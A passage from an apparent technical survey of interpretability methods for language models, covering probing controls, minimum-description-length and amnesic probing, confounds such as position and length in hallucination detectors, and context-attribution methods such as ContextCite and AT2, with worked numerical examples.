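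*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control in this way for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States at early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between state and label. All 50 probes at the layers examined in the main text had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain that difference. The same shuffle would work for an attention probe that scores the sentences of long answers.

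### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels. In their setup, two people have the same hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If both had a probe that gave the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label would take $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

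The variational code includes this cost explicitly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here α is a distribution over probe parameters that both people agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, which is small for a simple probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels.

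The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without one. Both people train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, and both retrain on everything sent so far. With *K* possible labels and *S* blocks, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

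where $B_s$ is block *s* and $q_{s-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

Suppose there are 100 labels of two kinds, and the first ten take 10 bits to encode. If ten examples are enough for a probe to give every later label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take 13.7 bits, for a total of 23.7. If a second probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen 50 examples and then reaches 0.9, the total is 57.6 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed five times as many examples.

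Voita and Titov's clearest result concerns ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context. A probe there scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and only 93.7% on the real ones, presumably because the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The variational code, however, needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and only 163 for the real ones. Accuracy wrongly ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten probe settings, and code length did so in none.

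They also probed a version of ELMo with random weights above layer 0. On a different dataset, a probe on its first layer still reached 95.7% accuracy for parts of speech, against 97.8% for the trained model. The code lengths were 273 kilobits for the random model and 209 for the trained one. An attention probe could use a similar baseline. A transformer with random weights may spread its attention almost evenly, but even uniform weights reveal how long the text is.

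A short code doesn't rule out a shortcut. Position is easy to learn, so labels that depend on it will also have a short code.

### Amnesic probing

To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's final hidden states and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Their method of removal has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
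2. Remove the directions it uses. For a single direction *w*, a hidden state *h* becomes

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

Any large change to a hidden state can do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the model the true value of the removed property and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

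| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
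| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information (45 tags) greatly reduced prediction accuracy. Part of that drop came from losing 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, since removing the same number of random dimensions also lowered accuracy, but supplying the tags again restored it to 92.7%. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because so few dimensions remained. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

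The test covers only the layer where the information is removed, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries before that layer. In these runs BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so the information may have mattered slightly. The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect.

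### Causal tests in 2025 and 2026

Removing hundreds of directions is a crude intervention. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) first used Elazar and colleagues' method and obtained broadly the same results, then replaced it with two methods intended to remove the target information more precisely. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes. For a property with two values, it removes one direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 22 or 36. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors that leaves a linear classifier no information about the property.

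Another test, called activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) uses it on a detector for models that operate software tools. Such a model may invent a detail the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. The detector, called the Latent Critic, is a small set of added weights that processes the tool call as the model writes it and then names any invented value. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh copied the Critic's hidden state from the point where it begins its verdict on a faulty call into a run on a correct call. The Critic then reported an invented value in 96% of cases.

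Patching the early layers changed almost nothing, and the effect peaked at layer 32. This late peak is unsurprising because the state at this position determines the next token, so replacing it near the end is almost the same as replacing the verdict. The experiment also intervenes on the detector, so it doesn't test whether the same information caused the original model to invent the date.

An intervention can also change more than intended. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, acknowledges this problem in its own experiment. The prompt says that an expert chose one of the answer options, and the model has to explain an answer that stays the same throughout. Switching the expert's choice changes both which option the prompt names and whether the expert agrees with the answer, and the design can't separate the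 two. Similarly, masking a head's attention to a passage increases its attention to other tokens if the softmax redistributes the freed weight.

### Token position and HaloProbe

Many claims about attention rest on comparing averages, without any intervention. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) show in *HaloProbe* that this can go badly wrong in image captioning. A vision-language model turns patches of an image into tokens, so attention to the image corresponds to attention to a supplied passage. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs and counted an object in a caption as hallucinated if the photograph's annotations omitted it. For each mention of an object, they averaged the attention that layers 5 to 18 gave to the 20 most-attended patches.

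Correct objects received more image attention overall, in line with earlier work. But when Zohrabi and colleagues compared mentions at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects received as much attention or more at most positions. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole data disappears or reverses within its parts. Invented numbers make the reversal easy to follow:

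| Object | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share of mentions that are early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average for correct objects is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, and for hallucinated ones 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. In general, with *A* as the attention, *y* as the label and *t* as the position,

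$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

so the averages can differ merely because $p(t \mid y)$ does. A detector that flags any mention with attention below 0.2 would be right for 80% of both kinds of object in this example. It would simply be flagging late mentions, even though at either position the hallucinated objects have the higher attention.

Repetition has a separate effect, because the model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again. Captions often repeat correct objects but usually mention hallucinated ones only once, so a larger share of hallucinated mentions are first mentions. Suppose that, at some position, image attention is 0.20 for first mentions and 0.10 for repeated ones, whether or not the object is real. If 90% of hallucinated mentions and 50% of correct ones are first mentions, average attention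 is 0.19 for hallucinated objects and 0.15 for correct ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

Averaging over layers hides further differences. In the first ten layers, attention to the image fell quickly and differed little between correct and hallucinated objects. In the last ten, it stayed fairly stable and was sometimes higher for hallucinated objects.

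### Training on balanced data

Zohrabi and colleagues therefore built their detector, HaloProbe, to keep each head's attention separate. Its main network receives the average and entropy of each head's attention to the top 20 patches, at the current and next tokens, along with the model's confidence and the object's position and repetition. They train this network on data in which half of the mentions are correct for any position and repetition, so these two features alone do not predict the label. The network's output *f* is the probability that the object is correct under this artificial balance.

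A second, very small network sees only position and repetition. It learns from the natural data and gives a probability *g*. The final probability is

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

This applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds from the two networks. When *f* is 0.7, an object gets a probability of 0.95 at a place in the caption where 90% of objects are correct, and 0.61 where only 40% are.

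Zohrabi and colleagues replaced groups of features with random noise to see what each contributed.

| Features left intact | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.935 |
| Attention and confidence | 0.921 |
| Confidence, position and repetition | 0.828 |
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |

Attention clearly adds information, though position and repetition are already quite predictive on their own. Attention to the image changes with position, so a probe can infer position from attention, and the 0.921 therefore doesn't show that position is unimportant. A better test uses data in which position no longer predicts the label. On that data, the main network's AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.877, so some of its original performance came from position, but most did not.

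Training on balanced data barely changed the AUROC on that test (0.877, against 0.876 with ordinary training), although accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. HaloProbe reduces reliance on position but doesn't eliminate it. On the hardest cases, which were hallucinated objects from early positions and correct ones from late positions, full HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier.

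Variables that confound an explanation, such as position and repetition, can still help a detector. Zohrabi and colleagues marked the objects that HaloProbe flagged in captions and had GPT-5 delete them. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%. Without the position and repetition features, it fell only to 37.4%.

In a test of an existing method meant to reduce hallucination by intervening directly on attention, the longest repeated sequence in a caption grew from an average of 3.2 tokens to 7.0, and one caption repeated "rice pilaf" endlessly. A change in the output after such an intervention may only mean that the intervention disrupted the model.

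### Response length

Answer length can be as misleading as position. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers to factual questions tend to be longer, and compared length with established hallucination detectors on three datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for two instruction-tuned models that saw five example answers in the prompt. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, and EigenScore measures the consistency of hidden states across samples.

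| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The best detector for each model beats every measure of length, but only by 0.02 to 0.03. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may be measuring little besides length. None of these detectors uses attention weights, but attention probes also need to be compared with measures of length, because features such as the lookback ratio depend directly on the length of the answer.

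Vijayvargiya and Lokesh check this more directly by testing the Latent Critic within bands of similar length. The share of faulty tool calls rose from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest, so length did help predict the label. Within each quarter, the Critic's AUROC was still between 0.955 and 0.980. Length can't explain those scores, although it still varied widely within the longest quarter (174 to 854 characters). In the longest tenth, AUROC fell to 0.865, but that group had only 31 calls and the margin of error was large. The Critic uses hidden states, but the same check can be applied to any detector.

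A plain word-matching detector had an AUROC of only 0.670. About 73% of the values that the user had supplied appeared in the conversation, but so did 51% of the invented ones.

Testing on different data can also expose shortcuts. A linear probe's score on the unmodified model's hidden states fell from 0.782 to 0.616 when tested on tools from another dataset. Successful transfer is weaker evidence, because a shortcut such as length may work on both datasets.

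### Labels made by other models

Most of the detectors discussed so far learned from labels that another model produced. If the errors in these labels are random, they make a probe look worse than it is. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples and a share ε of labels flipped at random in the test set, an AUROC of *A* becomes

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

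At ε = 0.1, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to have 0.86.

Systematic errors can make it look better. Researchers often mark an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fall below that threshold, even when they are correct. A detector that responds to length then gets credit for errors in the labels. With ROUGE labels, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral on one dataset when the prompt contained no examples, and with labels from GPT-4o-mini only 0.584. (The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.)

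GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 answers that included many disagreements between the two kinds of label, human annotators judged that 26% of the answers it marked wrong were correct. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained on automatic labels that agreed with human judgement 89% of the time, and had one person verify the test set. This keeps the labelling model's errors out of the test scores, but the scores then depend on a single annotator.

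### A checklist for probing results on attention

- Find out what the label records. In Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding, for example, "used" meant only that a token belonged to the reference answer.
- Check who assigned the labels, how often people agreed with them, and whether the labeller tends to make mistakes on long answers or unusual wording.
- Make sure that the training and test sets contain different documents, not just different tokens.
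- Look for a baseline that receives only position, length, repetition and word type. The gap between this baseline and the full probe matters more than the probe's score.
- Look for results within narrow bands of position and length, and check how many examples each band contains.
- Ask how the attention features depend on length by construction, and how much of the attention goes to sinks.
- If the claim concerns representation, look for a control task that matches the likely shortcut, such as labels shuffled among tokens at the same position.
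- If the result compares average attention, check whether it also holds for individual heads and layers.
- If the claim is that the model uses the information, look for an intervention on the model that produced the answer, an equally large control intervention, and evidence that the model still writes normal text.

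## Using attention to predict the effect of removing context

A probe that detects context use needs labels that record it. Removing parts of the context and measuring the effect provides these labels but is slow. Testing each sentence of a 98-sentence context separately takes 98 extra runs of the model. Researchers first reduced the number of runs by removing many sentences at once, and then by training a probe on attention weights to predict the effect of the removals.

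### Measuring influence by removal

The ContextCite method (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) divides the context into *d* sources, usually sentences. For each experiment, a list *v* of ones and zeros records which sources stay in the context.

1. Draw a random *v* in which every source has an even chance of staying.
2. Delete the other sources, run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability $f(v)$ of the original response. The model doesn't write a new response, so this takes only one forward pass (a single run through the network).
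3. Repeat this 32 times or more.
4. Fit a linear model to the results,

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

and use the weight $w_i$ as the score of source *i*.

The left side is the logit of the probability. It suits a linear model because it can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.8 has a logit of 1.39, and a probability of 0.1 has a logit of −2.20.

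The Antarctica example from the first section has 98 sentences, and ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 experiments. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, that pushes most weights to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and in this example 32 experiments were enough. A linear model fitted well because removing both important sentences had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects.

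The same procedure can score a single statement in a long response by using the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the preceding part of the response.

The scores measure how much each source influenced an answer, but they can also help check whether the sources support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B classified its own answers as correct or incorrect more reliably when given only the highest-scoring sources than when given the whole context. They also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases. This test favours methods that remove parts of the context, because the model was unlikely to produce the attacker's output from memory or from another sentence.

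### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare attribution methods with two measures. One is the top-*k* drop, which is the drop in log-probability from the first section when the *k* highest-scoring sources are removed together. If removing the top five sentences lowers the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.05, the drop is log 16, or 2.77. A larger drop means that the method found sources with more influence. For *k* = 1, no method can do better than leave-one-out, which removes each source in turn and so measures the drop directly. The top-*k* drop does not assess how a method scores the remaining sources.

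The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates a method's scores for all the sources. It is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measured probabilities over several random choices of which sources to keep. The prediction for each choice is the sum of the kept sources' scores. For example, if a method gives three sources scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction for keeping the first two is 0.9.

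| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Rank | Measured probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |

With $\delta_j$ as the difference between the two ranks in row *j* and *m* as the number of rows, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j \delta_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

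The method loses points only because it puts the first two rows in the wrong order. The LDS depends only on ranks, so the sums don't have to match the probabilities.

On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention. Average attention adds up the attention on a source's tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so testing it only on Llama-3-8B would have made it seem more reliable than it is.

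### One coefficient per head

Averaging treats all heads alike, although only a few of them, such as retrieval heads, copy information from the context. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced Attribution with Attention (AT2), which learns how much to rely on each head:

1. For a generated sentence *Y* and a source *s*, add up head *h*'s weights on the tokens of *s* and average over the tokens of *Y*:

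$$a_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} \alpha^{h}_{ji}$$

2. Score the source with one coefficient per head, the same for every text:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

3. To get training targets, mask a random half of the context's tokens in all layers and heads, and measure the probability of *Y*. Do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.
4. Predict the effect of each mask by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain. Adjust the coefficients $\theta_h$ until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the logits of the measured probabilities.

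Weighting heads by learned coefficients can reverse the ranking that average attention gives. Suppose one head puts 0.10 of its attention on the sentence that contains the answer and 0.02 on another sentence, while a second head puts 0.05 on the answer sentence and 0.40 on the other. Averaging the heads ranks the other sentence first, 0.21 to 0.075. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 5 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the answer sentence ranks first, 0.505 to 0.14.

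Training starts with equal coefficients for all heads, which is the same as averaging their attention, so any improvement comes from weighting heads differently. In one test, Phi-3.5-mini read a report on an American football game and wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the report. Other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words, and attention averaged over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. The AT2 scores looked much like those from 256 ablations of that text.

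Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers generated by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text. This was also true for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly.

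AT2 did about as well when trained on a general set of instructions as when trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. No simple rule about layers could replace the training, because the largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, AT2 needs less than half the time of one forward pass for each new answer, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. Including training, AT2 takes less compute than running 32 ablations per answer after about 2,000 answers. For a developer who wants to examine a few dozen answers, ContextCite takes less compute and also works without access to the attention weights.

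### Pruning the context

Language models often answer better when the context contains less irrelevant text. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer a question, used AT2 to estimate how much each passage influenced that answer, and had the model answer again with only the highest-scoring passages. Over 4,000 questions, this raised the F1 score more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per question. The scoring adds less compute than a forward pass, but the model also has to generate a second answer.

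Pruning can correct a wrong answer only if the relevant passages get high scores for that wrong answer. This fits the earlier finding that models often attend to the evidence without making full use of it. The improvement is weaker evidence that the scores measure influence, because a search engine that picked out the two relevant passages would help just as much, and its selection would not be based on what the model used the first time.

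### Attribution to intermediate thoughts

Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and AT2 can treat parts of these thoughts as sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on exam-style reasoning problems, then tested it on questions that require reasoning over a passage and on opinion questions about global issues. Again it beat average attention and gradients, and it did nearly as well as running many ablations on each example.

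In one example, the model answered that religious freedom fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 highlighted two places in the model's thoughts that contain the same list. The model may well have copied the list from there, but this doesn't show how it arrived at the list or at its opinion.

Masking a thought does not change the text of later thoughts. Suppose an early thought calculates a difference of 6 and a later one repeats that result. With the early thought masked, the model can still read the result from the later one, so the test shows little effect from the calculation. To include the calculation's indirect effect through later thoughts, one would have to change the early thought and let the model rewrite everything after it.

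*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures such total effects by resampling, and separately blocks all attention to a sentence to examine its more direct effects. The paper also examines receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with its total effect on later sentences. Nobody had trained the heads' weights to predict that effect, so the result doesn't count against AT2, but it suggests that picking heads with striking attention patterns isn't enough to determine which sentences are important.

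The measured effect of removing context also depends on the kind of mask. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights on a thought to zero and rescales the other weights, but leaves unchanged the keys and values of later thoughts, which may already contain information from the masked thought. The paper calls this an approximation that neglects second-order effects. AT2's training masks apply in every layer, so later tokens can't pick up the masked information.

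### Replications and rivals

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied nearly the same method to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, averaged each head's attention over each region, and learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 masks each. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP traces the output backwards through the network, and TAM uses the model's intermediate activations.

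| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The learned coefficients did about as well as the best slower methods, and the results for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking were similar. Replacing the linear formula with a larger neural network did not improve accuracy. These results are good evidence that the approach works outside the original experiments. However, Kang and colleagues extracted the training features only from cases with a correct final answer, and people most want an attribution when the answer is wrong.

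It may seem odd that random scores reach an LDS of 0.31. If each source has an even chance of staying and the effects $e_i$ of the sources simply add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured effects is

$$\frac{\sum_i \tau_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

This is above zero whenever all scores and effects are positive, because keeping more sources raises both the prediction and the probability. The LDS uses ranks but behaves similarly. Average attention's score of 0.40 was therefore only slightly better than chance here.

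In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that AT2 was worse than their own method at tracing an output back to malicious texts in a long context. They suggest that when several texts would each lead the model to the same output, attention may spread over them, so each gets less. They also suggest that the most useful heads may differ between tasks. This second explanation seems to conflict with AT2's good transfer from general instructions, but following a hidden command may involve different heads from summarising an article.

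*RCStat* (2025) selects heads with a statistic instead of learning coefficients from ablations. In its example from layer 15 of a model, the best head attended precisely to the correct number, while the average over heads also highlighted several unrelated tokens. This supports selecting heads rather than averaging them, but one example can't show which selection method is best.

Other ablation-based methods have reported higher scores than ContextCite. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which sources to remove next. It reports a top-3 drop of 0.917 on one dataset, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random choices, with the same number of model calls. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) traces the actions of AI agents to sentences in their records. ContextCite and leave-one-out ranked a correct sentence first in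 81.25% of cases, and the paper's own method did so in 93.75%. These figures equal 13/16 and 15/16, so the gap may come from as few as two cases. Matching ContextCite is therefore a respectable result for AT2, but higher scores are possible.

### What causal labels add

The 2019 tests of attention mostly used the weights directly and found them an unreliable guide to what mattered. AT2 also uses attention weights, but it learns from the measured effects of removing text. Its success suggests that the weights of all heads together contain much of the information about influence, even though a single weight or a plain average often doesn't reveal it. This answers part of the case against attention but gives no reason to trust an ordinary attention map.

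The labels also distinguish AT2 from the probe of Huang and colleagues, which could succeed just by locating the answer. If the heads attend to a word in AT2's training data but removing it changes nothing, that example does not train AT2 to predict a large effect. AT2 might fail if a developer trained a model to keep attention away from the words it uses, but a low LDS would reveal this.

Predicting the effect of removing context is easier than explaining it. Suppose two heads always attend to the same tokens, but only one passes anything on to the rest of the model. Their attention weights predict influence equally well, so training a predictor on them can't determine which head should get the coefficient. Finding out would require ablating the heads themselves. A fixed coefficient also can't account for differences between the value vectors that one head copies from different tokens.

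Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another mismatch between attention weights and the training target. A model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to words relevant to either, but the training target concerns only the word that the model generated. They also acknowledge that attention weights reflect only first-order effects and miss interactions between input tokens.

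### Unusual inputs

The ablations create strange texts. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences each time, which can leave a pronoun without the name it refers to. AT2's training masks hide about half of all tokens, leaving the model with fragments of sentences. Some of the change in probability may therefore come from the damage to the text, as Bastings and Filippova warned.

Using random halves also measures something slightly different from what a reader is likely to want to know, which is the effect of removing one sentence from an otherwise complete context. With 98 sentences, a random draw almost never keeps 90 or more, so the fitted weight describes the sentence's average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing.

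Deleting text differs from masking it because deletion moves all later words to earlier positions, while masking keeps the positions but makes the softmax redistribute attention among the remaining tokens. AT2's coefficients transferred from masked tokens to sentences, which suggests that they don't depend closely on the size of the pieces. That test also relied on ablation, so it can't reveal distortions that all ablation measurements share.

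### Redundant and joint evidence

The most serious difficulty arises when sources interact. *TracLLM* (2025) gives the example of the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie", which the model has to derive from two texts together. Suppose one text compares Alice with Bob, the other compares Bob with Charlie, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 with both texts and 0.1 otherwise. In a second case, two texts each state the whole answer, and the answer's probability is 0.9 unless both are missing. The table gives the scores on the logit scale. The linear fit weights all four combinations of texts equally and uses no penalty.

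| Measurement | Both texts needed | Either text enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one text | 4.39 | 0 |
| Linear weight of each text | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Effect of removing both texts | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Leave-one-out gives each text full credit in the first case and none in the second. Unlike leave-one-out scores, the linear weights always add up to the joint effect, but they are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the model needed one text or both. The linear model also predicts the wrong probabilities. In the second case, it gives 0.75 with one text and 0.25 with neither, instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

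With more copies, the weights shrink quickly. A copy changes the probability only if the random draw has removed all the others, so with *m* copies each gets a weight of $4.39/2^{m-1}$. For five copies that is 0.27 each and 1.37 in total, far below the joint effect. Shapley values avoid this shortfall. A source's Shapley value is its contribution when the sources are added one at a time, averaged over the possible orders, so five copies would get 0.88 each. However, an accurate average needs many model runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which text to keep, and considers leave-one-out reasonable when compute is limited but not the best choice for accuracy.

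Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. For about a fifth of the questions they could assess, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the dataset listed as evidence. For financial reports, the share was 54%. An AI model identified these copies, and a review by two people suggested that it had missed some.

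Yuan and colleagues then took questions that models had answered correctly and whose input contained a copy of the fact. They first masked only the listed evidence and then every copy they had found. The last column shows the results of the same test for facts without a known copy.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, listed evidence masked | Still correct, all copies masked | No known copy, evidence masked |
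|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers survived the first mask but not the second. Someone who masked only the listed evidence would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples were small, but the effect was much larger than when random lines covering the same area were masked. Some answers survived even the second mask because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

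They also ran ContextCite with 128 ablations on the text-only model. When a copy was present, the listed evidence scored about a third as high as it did without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All copies together scored about as high as a single piece of evidence normally does, so ContextCite had split the credit among them, much as in the example with two texts.

A partial remedy is to find the copies first and mask them as a group. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for passages that state the same fact, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one place and masking every annotated copy. They note that this still doesn't identify which copy the model read. If removing either of two copies has the same effect, AT2 could get a lower LDS for correctly putting most of its score on the copy the model read.

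### Facts the model already knows

The model's memory can hold another copy of information in the context, and masking the text does not remove that copy. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared attributions before and after training a model on some of the information in its context. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement between the two rankings of context segments for Llama 3 8B was only 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods they tested, including ContextCite.

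Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has already learned the fact. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to help people verify answers, but scores meant to measure causal influence should change, since a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it. But they are right that neither the top-*k* drop nor the LDS can reveal the problem, because both also rely on removing context.

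*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing context reveals if a claim came from that context or from memory. ContextCite with 64 ablations had an AUROC of 0.507 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than guessing. Removing one source at a time gave 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. Removal hardly lowered a claim's probability when the model could have produced it from memory or from another passage, whichever source the model had used.

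## Distinguishing context from memory in hidden states

Hidden states may show whether an answer came from the passage or from memory even when removing the passage doesn't, because they contain both what the attention heads copied and what the feed-forward blocks added. Attention weights show only where the heads read from, and a model can still attend to the passage while its feed-forward blocks supply the fact it writes.

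### Two routes to the capital of France

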